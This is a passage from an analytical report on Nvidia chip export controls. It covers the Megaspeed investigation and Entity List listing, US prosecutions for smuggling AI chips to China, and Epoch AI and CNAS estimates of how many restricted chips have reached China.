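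Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a company there can send an H100 to China in violation of American rules without necessarily breaking Singaporean law. But it may commit fraud if it lies to the seller about where the chip is going. In a separate case over server purchases, police charged three people with fraud by false representation in February 2025. By July 2026 they had charged a fourth person and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

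To prove this kind of fraud, investigators need to know what the buyer told the seller, who may be in another country. Koh (2026) reported in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that Singapore asked for information about the American server maker Super Micro in 2025 but received little information or help. In November 2026 the authorities announced that, because of the limited information available to them, they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases or committed related offenses. Police were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

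This outcome is less favorable to Huang than a finding that the declarations were accurate, but it is far from an accusation. It does not directly affect the US case, which concerns different laws. If the missing information was in American files, US prosecutors may have a better chance of getting it than the Singapore police did.

Singapore's government identified Alice Huang as Megaspeed's CEO, chairperson and one of its "key controllers" when the investigation began, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026), an Associated Press story. Officials questioned her and withheld her passport in 2025. They suspected that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and have since barred her from returning to Singapore. The Associated Press could not reach her for comment.

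On paper, Huang had given up her directorship by November 2023, and all her shares belonged to Tan Yong Pong's company. If she was still one of Megaspeed's controllers in 2025, an analyst who relied on the share register would have missed her. This is the strongest official support for C4ADS's decision to look behind the company's stated ownership. Culper Research had raised the same doubt in May 2026, quoting a Megaspeed employee who called Huang "actually still our boss", but Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls.

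Her influence would not establish who owns Megaspeed, because a person can control a company through an executive post or an agreement with its shareholders. Tan may still own his shares in the ordinary sense. Her influence also would not automatically bring Megaspeed under the 2023 headquarters rule, since a Chinese citizen can run a company based in Singapore. For the rule to apply, investigators would need to show that she was acting for a Chinese company or that Megaspeed's real head office was in China.

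Greenwood and Cameron reported in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore's government also stressed that its investigation of Huang was not about espionage. The New York Times had reported that US officials believed she was a Chinese spy. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not reached that conclusion, and Beijing called the allegations unsubstantiated.

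### Megaspeed's reply and internal investigation

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that media claims about its supply chain and operations "are not supported by verifiable evidence". It did not respond to specific allegations. In a November 12 statement issued under Tan's name, the company said it took its duties under US export law "extremely seriously", had cooperated with BIS inspections and would cooperate with other American authorities.

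The company also said that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, about two months after the BIS agents interviewed her, and has no role there now. Her departure does little to separate Megaspeed from the conduct under investigation, because Speedmatrix made its large purchases in the year to June 2025, and according to both governments Huang was still in charge for at least part of that year.

On November 15 Megaspeed announced that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. They should be able to see bank statements, customer contracts and messages that no reporter or research group has seen. They could establish who paid for the company's growth in 2024, when its total assets rose roughly 90-fold to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records that ABC News cites. But the lawyers work for Megaspeed, which can decide how much of their report to publish. A list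 of serial numbers and locations would be more useful evidence than a bare statement that the lawyers found nothing wrong, which would add little to the company's denials.

### The Entity List filing of November 23, 2026

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in a final rule that took effect when it was filed on November 23, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces the entries:

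| Listed under | Company | Location and other names in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Four places, including Johor Bahru and Kuala Lumpur |
| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | Three addresses in Johor and Selangor |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd. | The same three addresses as PT Megaspeed International |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Bras Basah Road; also called Apex |
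| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Beach Road and Collyer Quay; also called 7Road International |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Sin Ming Lane and Venture Drive |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Bangkok; also called 7Road International |

Shilov described the other six as Megaspeed's affiliates, but BIS does not state who owns any of the seven or how they are connected. Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International share unit B0342 in Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in Johor, and MSFusion has an address at B0341, which is probably next door. These addresses make a business relationship plausible but do not prove one.

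Apex seems to belong to a different group. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies it as a subsidiary of Alibaba, which Bloomberg had named as a key Megaspeed customer. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not explain what Apex had done to be put on the list.

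The companies' locations are in some doubt. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026) reports that Malaysia recognizes only two of the three companies that BIS listed there. The one it doesn't recognize may be PT Megaspeed International, because "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company and Megaspeed also had data centers in Indonesia.

Each of the seven companies now needs a license for every item covered by US export law, not only AI chips, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. The requirement probably covers the spare parts that the Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed after the June 2025 ban. BIS exempted goods already on their way on November 23 under a genuine order if they arrived by December 23.

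BIS gave a one-sentence reason, citing a "significant risk" that the seven companies were diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users or uses, or would begin to. The Entity List also covers organizations that have already acted against US interests, so BIS could have accused the companies of past diversion if it had been ready to, but it chose the ground that requires the least proof. The rule includes no example of a diverted chip, no Chinese recipient and no date.

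Still, BIS must have "specific and articulable facts" behind a listing, and its investigators have seen records that C4ADS has not. Their judgment is good evidence that the concern about Megaspeed has a basis beyond press reports. It would be stronger if the timing were easier to explain. BIS waited 17 months after its end-use check, then acted within two weeks of Jensen Huang's resignation, as Senator Pete Ricketts was proposing a bill to force a decision. 日本時事新聞 found that BIS had added nobody else to the list in 2026. President Trump said that Lutnick had been careful not to upset China, which would explain the delay even if the evidence had not changed.

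C4ADS published its report two and a half months before the listing. Its finding that Megaspeed's owners "may have ties" to China remains unproved because neither government has published an ownership chain. The official documents confirm that Megaspeed was formerly called 7Road International, and Singapore's account supports the suspicion that the public share register was incomplete. The documents do not support C4ADS's broader portrayal of Megaspeed as a route for chips into China, and they contain nothing about the 56 chips at Chinese universities or the 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

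Bot Mutiny found no report of charges against Megaspeed as of November 24. That day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said investigations and talks with American authorities were continuing. He said he did not want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" to get around American export controls.

### The dispute over the omitted footnote

Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, wrote that the listing barred Megaspeed from "U.S.-made semiconductors". Specialists soon disagreed about whether the listing covers chips such as the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

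The Entity List applies only to items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These include anything shipped from the United States, as well as foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content or meet the conditions of a foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can extend the regulations' reach for particular companies by attaching a footnote to their entries. Footnote 4 brings certain foreign-made goods under the EAR when a listed company is involved in the transaction. BIS used it for Chinese organizations in 2022 and again in its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

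The Megaspeed entries have no such footnote. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favors tougher controls on China, therefore questioned whether the listing gave BIS enough authority to stop the seven companies from buying AI chips. BIS spokesman Thomas Wackman rejected this reading, saying that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful "even if the chips are produced outside the United States". A Commerce official said that BIS did not need the footnote because existing regulations already gave it jurisdiction over advanced chips.

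The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably has the better argument for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Four days before the listing, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement for sending such chips to those three countries and to Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement would accomplish very little if it left out chips made in Taiwan. Megaspeed's suppliers therefore already needed a license to send an H200 to any of these countries, and officials would have reviewed applications case by case. The listing replaced that review with a presumption of denial.

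McGuire's objection is stronger for less powerful chips. Suppose a Taiwanese distributor sends Speedmatrix graphics cards that fall below the advanced-chip thresholds and contain little controlled American technology. With footnote 4, US law might cover the sale, but without it the distributor could argue that the cards were never subject to the EAR. The same cards shipped from California would clearly need a license. The footnote might also matter if Megaspeed opened a data center in a country outside the November 19 rule, although BIS says its authority over advanced chips is already broad enough.

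The listing also does not automatically cover Megaspeed subsidiaries that are not among the seven named. A September 2025 rule would extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organizations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until January 10, 2027. Until then, a seller would still need the usual license to send advanced chips to an unlisted subsidiary in Southeast Asia, but would not face the presumption of denial that applies to Megaspeed itself.

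## Criminal cases over smuggled Nvidia chips

Megaspeed faced no public charges in late November 2026, but US prosecutors have brought several other cases over Nvidia hardware bound for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* covers five of them, with 14 defendants in total. The court files contain evidence that customs entries and company registers usually lack, such as bank transfers, private messages and the false paperwork.

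Messages are especially useful evidence because export crimes depend on what people knew. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an exchange from March 2024. Matthew Kelly, a New York marketing executive, allegedly drafted a pitch for partners who could help move Nvidia GPUs to China. His business partner, Stanley Yi Zheng, allegedly told him to delete every mention of China because it would attract the US government's attention, and added that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Kelly did not respond to a request for comment, and Gerut could not reach Zheng.

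Court documents differ in how much they prove. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account, such as the one signed by a Commerce Department agent that the Department of Justice (2025) filed in Houston. An indictment comes from a grand jury, which hears the prosecution's evidence without the defense and decides only whether there is probable cause. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence because the defendant admits the crime in court, but defendants often negotiate what they admit, and a plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt.

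### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025. The case became public that December, when prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

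The $160 million is roughly what Hsu initially agreed to pay the computer maker Lenovo for more than 7,000 GPUs, according to The Wire China's reporting from the court papers. His first order, for $10.8 million, was for 60 H100 baseboards, each of which holds up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The chips flew from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. His next order was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million, and BIS agents stopped its first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* describes the whole $160 million as sales to Chinese businesses, but that figure is not the value of the chips that reached China.

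Hsu's second order came to about $23,000 per chip. In 2026 Shenzhen University paid the equivalent of about $36,000 for each H100, and Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,500 for each H200. The price gap gives some idea of why people take the risk, although the purchases are more than a year apart and several sellers may have shared the difference. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Wire China that he believes many smugglers are opportunists, some with a legitimate trading business on the side.

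Lenovo told the magazine that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

Two other men had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China reported on their cases. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods. They allege that people working for him replaced Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, and that the export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. They charged Benlin Yuan, who heads the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, with conspiring to violate export law. Yuan allegedly helped organize inspections of the relabeled chips and discussed giving US authorities false information about the customer. Lawyers for both men did not respond to the magazine.

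In May 2025, BIS agents quietly removed GPUs from a New Jersey warehouse, and the people waiting for them apparently assumed someone had stolen them. A person connected to Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, offered an undercover agent $1 million for their return. After a team inspected the chips, an affiliate wired the money to a government-controlled account.

Records list one individual as the owner of Fortune Global. The Wire China linked the company to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, through the email address used to set up Fortune Global's website and a supplier's filings that described Fortune Global as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not respond. C4ADS uses a similar method, but The Wire China had a better starting point because court papers had already identified Fortune Global as a buyer of the chips.

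Hsu was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026, and faced up to ten years in prison. EconoTimes reported on December 1, 2026 that the five cases it reviewed included judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it did not say which defendants they involved. It is therefore unclear from that account what happened to Hsu or whether the evidence ruling helps Gong or Yuan.

### The Florida case

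The smallest of the three main cases most closely matches the shipments C4ADS investigated. In November 2025 federal agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, all of whom lived in the United States. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists charges of conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that the four sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

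The alleged U.S. buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho and Li owned. Prosecutors say it never took part in a real estate transaction. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Ho tried to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty". A seller who checked the company's registration would have had reason to question the purchase.

Prosecutors allege that Raymond supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the indictment describes the company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. C4ADS emphasizes resellers without Nvidia credentials, but if the allegations are right, chips also reached China through a licensed distributor. Raymond did not respond to requests for comment, and ArcaMax reported that Ho's lawyer declined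 to comment.

The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. If that money paid only for the 400 A100s, it comes to about $9,700 per chip, less than the roughly $11,000 that a public institution in Shenzhen paid in 2026. Some of it may have been for the exports that failed. FOX 13 reports that the scheme "made" nearly $4 million, but that figure doesn't subtract what the defendants paid for the chips.

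In December 2026, EconoTimes still described the central claims as allegations. It mentioned judgments without identifying the defendants, so some of those judgments may have resolved charges in Florida.

### The Super Micro case

The largest sums by far appear in an indictment that prosecutors in New York unsealed in March 2026. It charges three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The original charges were for conspiring to violate export law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Super Micro is not a defendant.

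The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call "Company-1" ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics company repackage them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False records identified Company-1 as the end user. The restricted chips in the indictment are H100s, H200s and Blackwell-generation B200s.

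Company-1 allegedly paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, a sum that press reports often give as the size of the smuggling scheme. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure. They also allege that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme, so the total could be much higher, but they do not say in the release that every server Company-1 bought ended up in China.

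Prosecutors say that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. EconoTimes reports that the staff recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 count. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection that December. Inspectors who only count boxes and serial numbers can miss every replica, and they have a better chance of noticing if they switch the machines on. Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed also relied on site visits, although neither the US nor the Singaporean government has publicly accused Megaspeed of using replicas.

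Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea supports the account of the scheme much more strongly than an indictment alone would, even if he did not admit every detail. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. He is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027, according to EconoTimes.

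Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three, told Reuters that the indictment did not name it as a defendant and had not affected its operations.

### The same countries and intermediaries

Malaysia is the clearest overlap between the criminal cases and C4ADS's shipments. It was one of the two transit countries in the Florida case, and some of the money that paid Hsu came through intermediaries there. It also appears in a newer case against Greg Lui, a California business owner arrested on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork to smuggle servers to China through third countries. *California tech CEO arrested,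 faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore. Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations against Lui.

Thailand, which C4ADS's trade finding does not cover, comes up at least as often. It appears in the Florida exports and in Hsu's second order, for which he told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that Zheng, Kelly and a third man also planned to send chips through Thailand. The official accounts of these cases do not mention Vietnam or India. Five prosecutions are too few to rank the routes, but Thailand may be a route that C4ADS missed because of the trade records it searched.

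The types of intermediary vary less from case to case than the countries do. A company with a plausible reason to buy chips places the order, a supplier accepts what it says about who will use them, and a logistics firm moves the goods. Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Company-1 all allegedly acted as the buyer. They were near the start of the supply chain, while the obscure resellers in C4ADS's procurement records were at the end, selling to universities inside China.

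The court documents do little to connect the smuggled chips to their final users in China. Hsu's first buyer was an unnamed company in Shenzhen, and none of the official releases traces a chip to a university that C4ADS named. An FBI official alleged that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, but the announcement does not identify an agency. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that quantities like Hsu's would not support the largest AI systems but might go to research institutions or military users with smaller clusters. His assessment is consistent with the procurement records, but it isn't evidence that these chips went to such buyers.

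### What trade data would have shown

A search for chip names would probably have missed the relabeled chips in Operation Gatekeeper, because their export papers allegedly described them as generic computer parts. C4ADS's search might also have missed Hsu's first order because it went through Singapore, not Vietnam, India or Malaysia.

The two successful Florida shipments could be among C4ADS's 50 if an exporter in Malaysia truthfully wrote "A100" on the export forms. Their dates fall within C4ADS's period, and Malaysia is one of its three countries. Prosecutors allege that the defendants lied about the destination, but their announcement doesn't include the description of the goods on the Malaysian forms. If so, at about $10,000 a chip, the two shipments would account for roughly $4 million of C4ADS's $13.4 million.

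In the Super Micro case, an analyst might have traced the servers to Southeast Asia but not onward to China. Company-1 was supposed to look like an ordinary customer, so its suppliers had no need to hide the shipments to Southeast Asia, and the unmarked boxes were used only after that. Customs data might therefore have shown a company importing far more hardware than it could use. Bloomberg looked for this mismatch when it compared Megaspeed's imports with its data centers. For schemes of this size, looking for such a mismatch seems more promising than searching for a shipment to China labeled "H100".

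The sums in the cases measure different things, so only some of them are comparable with C4ADS's total:

| Amount | What it measures | Multiple of C4ADS's $13.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.89 million | Alleged wire transfers from China in the Florida case | 0.3 |
| $10.8 million | Hsu's first order, which reached Hong Kong | 0.8 |
| $160 million | Chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export | 12 |
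| $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 in the Super Micro case | 38 |
| $2.5 billion | All of Company-1's alleged purchases | 187 |

Hsu's first order was worth four-fifths as much as the 50 shipments, totaling $13.4 million, that C4ADS found over three years. If the Super Micro allegations are right, one organized buyer could move far more than that total in a month. The court cases support C4ADS's statement that it undercounted the trade, but they also make its total less useful as a guide to the trade's size.

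### Which schemes reach an American court

Prosecutors can charge only the schemes they discover, and discovery often involves luck. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents received information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, apparently from someone who chose to report them. Groups that discuss their plans in writing are also easier to prosecute, so the case files may make smugglers look more careless than they usually are.

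The criminal cases are also biased toward smuggling with ties to the United States. All four Florida defendants lived in the United States, and Hsu bought his chips there. Heim noted that people had long suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, while Hsu's group operated where law enforcement was much more active. A trader who buys Taiwanese-made servers in Malaysia and sends them to Hong Kong may break US law without coming within reach of an American court. Even in the Super Micro case, one defendant is still in Taiwan, and the March indictment did not charge the executives of Company-1.

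Foreign prosecutors can fill some of this gap. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over alleged exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The nine reportedly include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 would hold 592 chips, more than ten times C4ADS's university count.

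Unlike trade data, court files can reveal smuggling attempts that failed. Zheng's group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but an unnamed company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second order for 500 also fell through. Customs records would not show either order because no servers crossed a border. These failures are evidence that sellers' checks sometimes work, although prosecutors are unlikely to hear about every order that a seller turns down.

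The cases also lag behind the smuggling. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop. The three main prosecutions mostly concern shipments in 2024 and 2025, before Washington began to license H200 sales to China. If legal supply has since reduced smuggling, or smugglers have moved to Blackwell chips, the change may not appear in court records for some time.

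## Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China

Court files and customs records cover only the smuggling that somebody caught or recorded. C4ADS (2026) argues that if any such cases appear in open records, the real problem must be larger. Epoch AI's April 2026 study, the most detailed attempt to measure the total, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

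An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they perform per second. By this measure, an A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5. A smuggler who switches from H100s to B200s therefore more than doubles the computing power in each shipment with the same number of chips.

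### Evidence of diversion

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips being used in China.

On the supply side, it listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations, and left out attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged Super Micro scheme (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed (111,000 H100-equivalents) make up nearly 90% of that total.

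Epoch AI then adjusted these allegations downward. It assumed that 50–100% of the Super Micro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. It also applied a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, with a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, with a median assumption that 25% of diversion is detected. That figure was influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

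Taking the middle of each range shows roughly how the calculation works:

- Three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all the smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents.
- At 80% accuracy, that falls to 153,000.
- If 153,000 is a quarter of the true amount, the true amount is about 610,000.

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the researchers choose, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, given those ranges. The median estimate for diversion was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

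### Evidence of resale inside China

The estimate from the Chinese end builds on work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, the figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

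Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it followed CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 sellers, and for 2025 it widened the range to between 20 and 200. It assumed each seller sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,500 chips each would sell about 112,000 chips.

Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had restricted the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single seller. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers like these, and added the rest to its estimate. Its median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

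Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them pulls the median up.

The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's computing power for AI. Epoch AI puts the alleged diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the 660,000 to that figure makes the smuggled share 35% of the total. The share would be about 19% at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

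### The assumptions that matter most

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. In the simplified calculation above, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents and a rate of 80% gives 190,000, which spans almost the whole published range for diversion. Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips, and it may differ from the rate for tax evasion. Epoch AI acknowledges this, but it gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

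The simplified estimate also depends on two large cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro. Nvidia says it later found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*), and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without Megaspeed, the estimate falls from 610,000 to about 430,000. A skeptic could also count only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China in the Super Micro case, which would lower the estimate to about 190,000, well below Epoch AI's range. That narrower count became harder to defend in October 2026, when one of the three defendants pleaded guilty.

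The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, so it can count the same chip twice if one broker sells it to another, who sells it to a data center. CNAS reports that most of the sellers in press interviews worked with several distributors, so this may happen often. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate their stock to reporters who might be customers.

Combining the two estimates makes the result look more certain than it is. Averaging them narrows the range, which is fair only if they have separate sources of error. Both rely on some of the same news reports, and five of the alleged cases appear on both lists.

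The estimates from CNAS, Epoch AI and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, agree fairly well, partly because they draw on some of the same earlier work. Zakaria reached a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but started from the CNAS estimate for 2024. Epoch AI thanks Zakaria and the two CNAS researchers for their comments on its own study.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
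|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria, as given by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics is a more independent check on Epoch AI's estimate. At $34,000 per chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports, the gap would represent about 94,000 chips, or a fifth of Epoch AI's median. This is the right order of magnitude for one country over two years.

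Some later claims are higher. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that their data show restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts "ultimately ended up in China". At typical server power, excluding cooling, that could mean 1.2 million H100s, or 900,000 Blackwell chips with the computing power of more than 2 million H100s. The figure dates from December 2026, so it may include nearly a year of shipments that Epoch AI's figure does not.

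### C4ADS's totals on the same scale

The 56 university chips that C4ADS counted cost $1.7 million, or about $30,400 each. At that price, the $13.4 million in shipments it identified would contain about 440 chips. Together with the university chips, that makes roughly 500.

If all 500 chips were H100s, Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 1,300 times as large, with a range of 580 to 3,200 times. A different price would not change this comparison much. If the shipments held only A100s at about $12,000 each, there would be around 1,100 of them, but with the computing power of only 350 H100s.

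The short search period explains little of this gap. C4ADS searched six and a half months of procurement records, ending 39 months after the controls took effect. At the same rate, all 39 months would yield about 340 university chips. Most of the gap must come from chips that could not appear in those records, such as those bought by private companies or shipped under a false description.

The two totals also measure different things. C4ADS counted chips named in documents, while Epoch AI estimated all smuggling, including any that left no public trace. Some of the university chips may have entered China before the rules changed, and so not have been smuggled. Others may have arrived in one of the 50 shipments, so adding C4ADS's two figures could count them twice. The ratio of the two totals, 1 to 1,300, is therefore not a measure of how much smuggling appears in public records.

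C4ADS's records are more useful for showing who buys chips and through whom, which Epoch AI's simulation cannot do.

### Chips rented abroad

All these figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese customers use remotely. Until BIS issued new rules in November 2026, such remote use was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese article from August 2026 written by the magazine Caijing and published by 华尔街见闻, lists three kinds of conduct that could still lead to penalties: renting restricted computing power without permission while on the Entity List or a US sanctions list, hiding the real customer behind a shell company or false documents, and moving the chips to China. Data center staff told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training their models abroad and running them in China. Training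 needs the most powerful chips, while a finished model can often run on weaker ones.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the chips, in 32 racks of 72, for about $100 million after it had INF Tech as a customer, and installed them in Jakarta. Lawyers said the arrangement was legal. INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with US export controls, and Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received the chips.

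Those racks have the computing power of about 5,800 H100s, more than ten times everything C4ADS counted. Other deals are much larger. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those chips are equivalent to about 91,000 H100s. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers.

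The available totals are less reliable. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the first figure is right, renting gave Chinese companies more computing power in 2026 than all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 could provide, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. Grunewald, who helped produce the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's computing power for AI.

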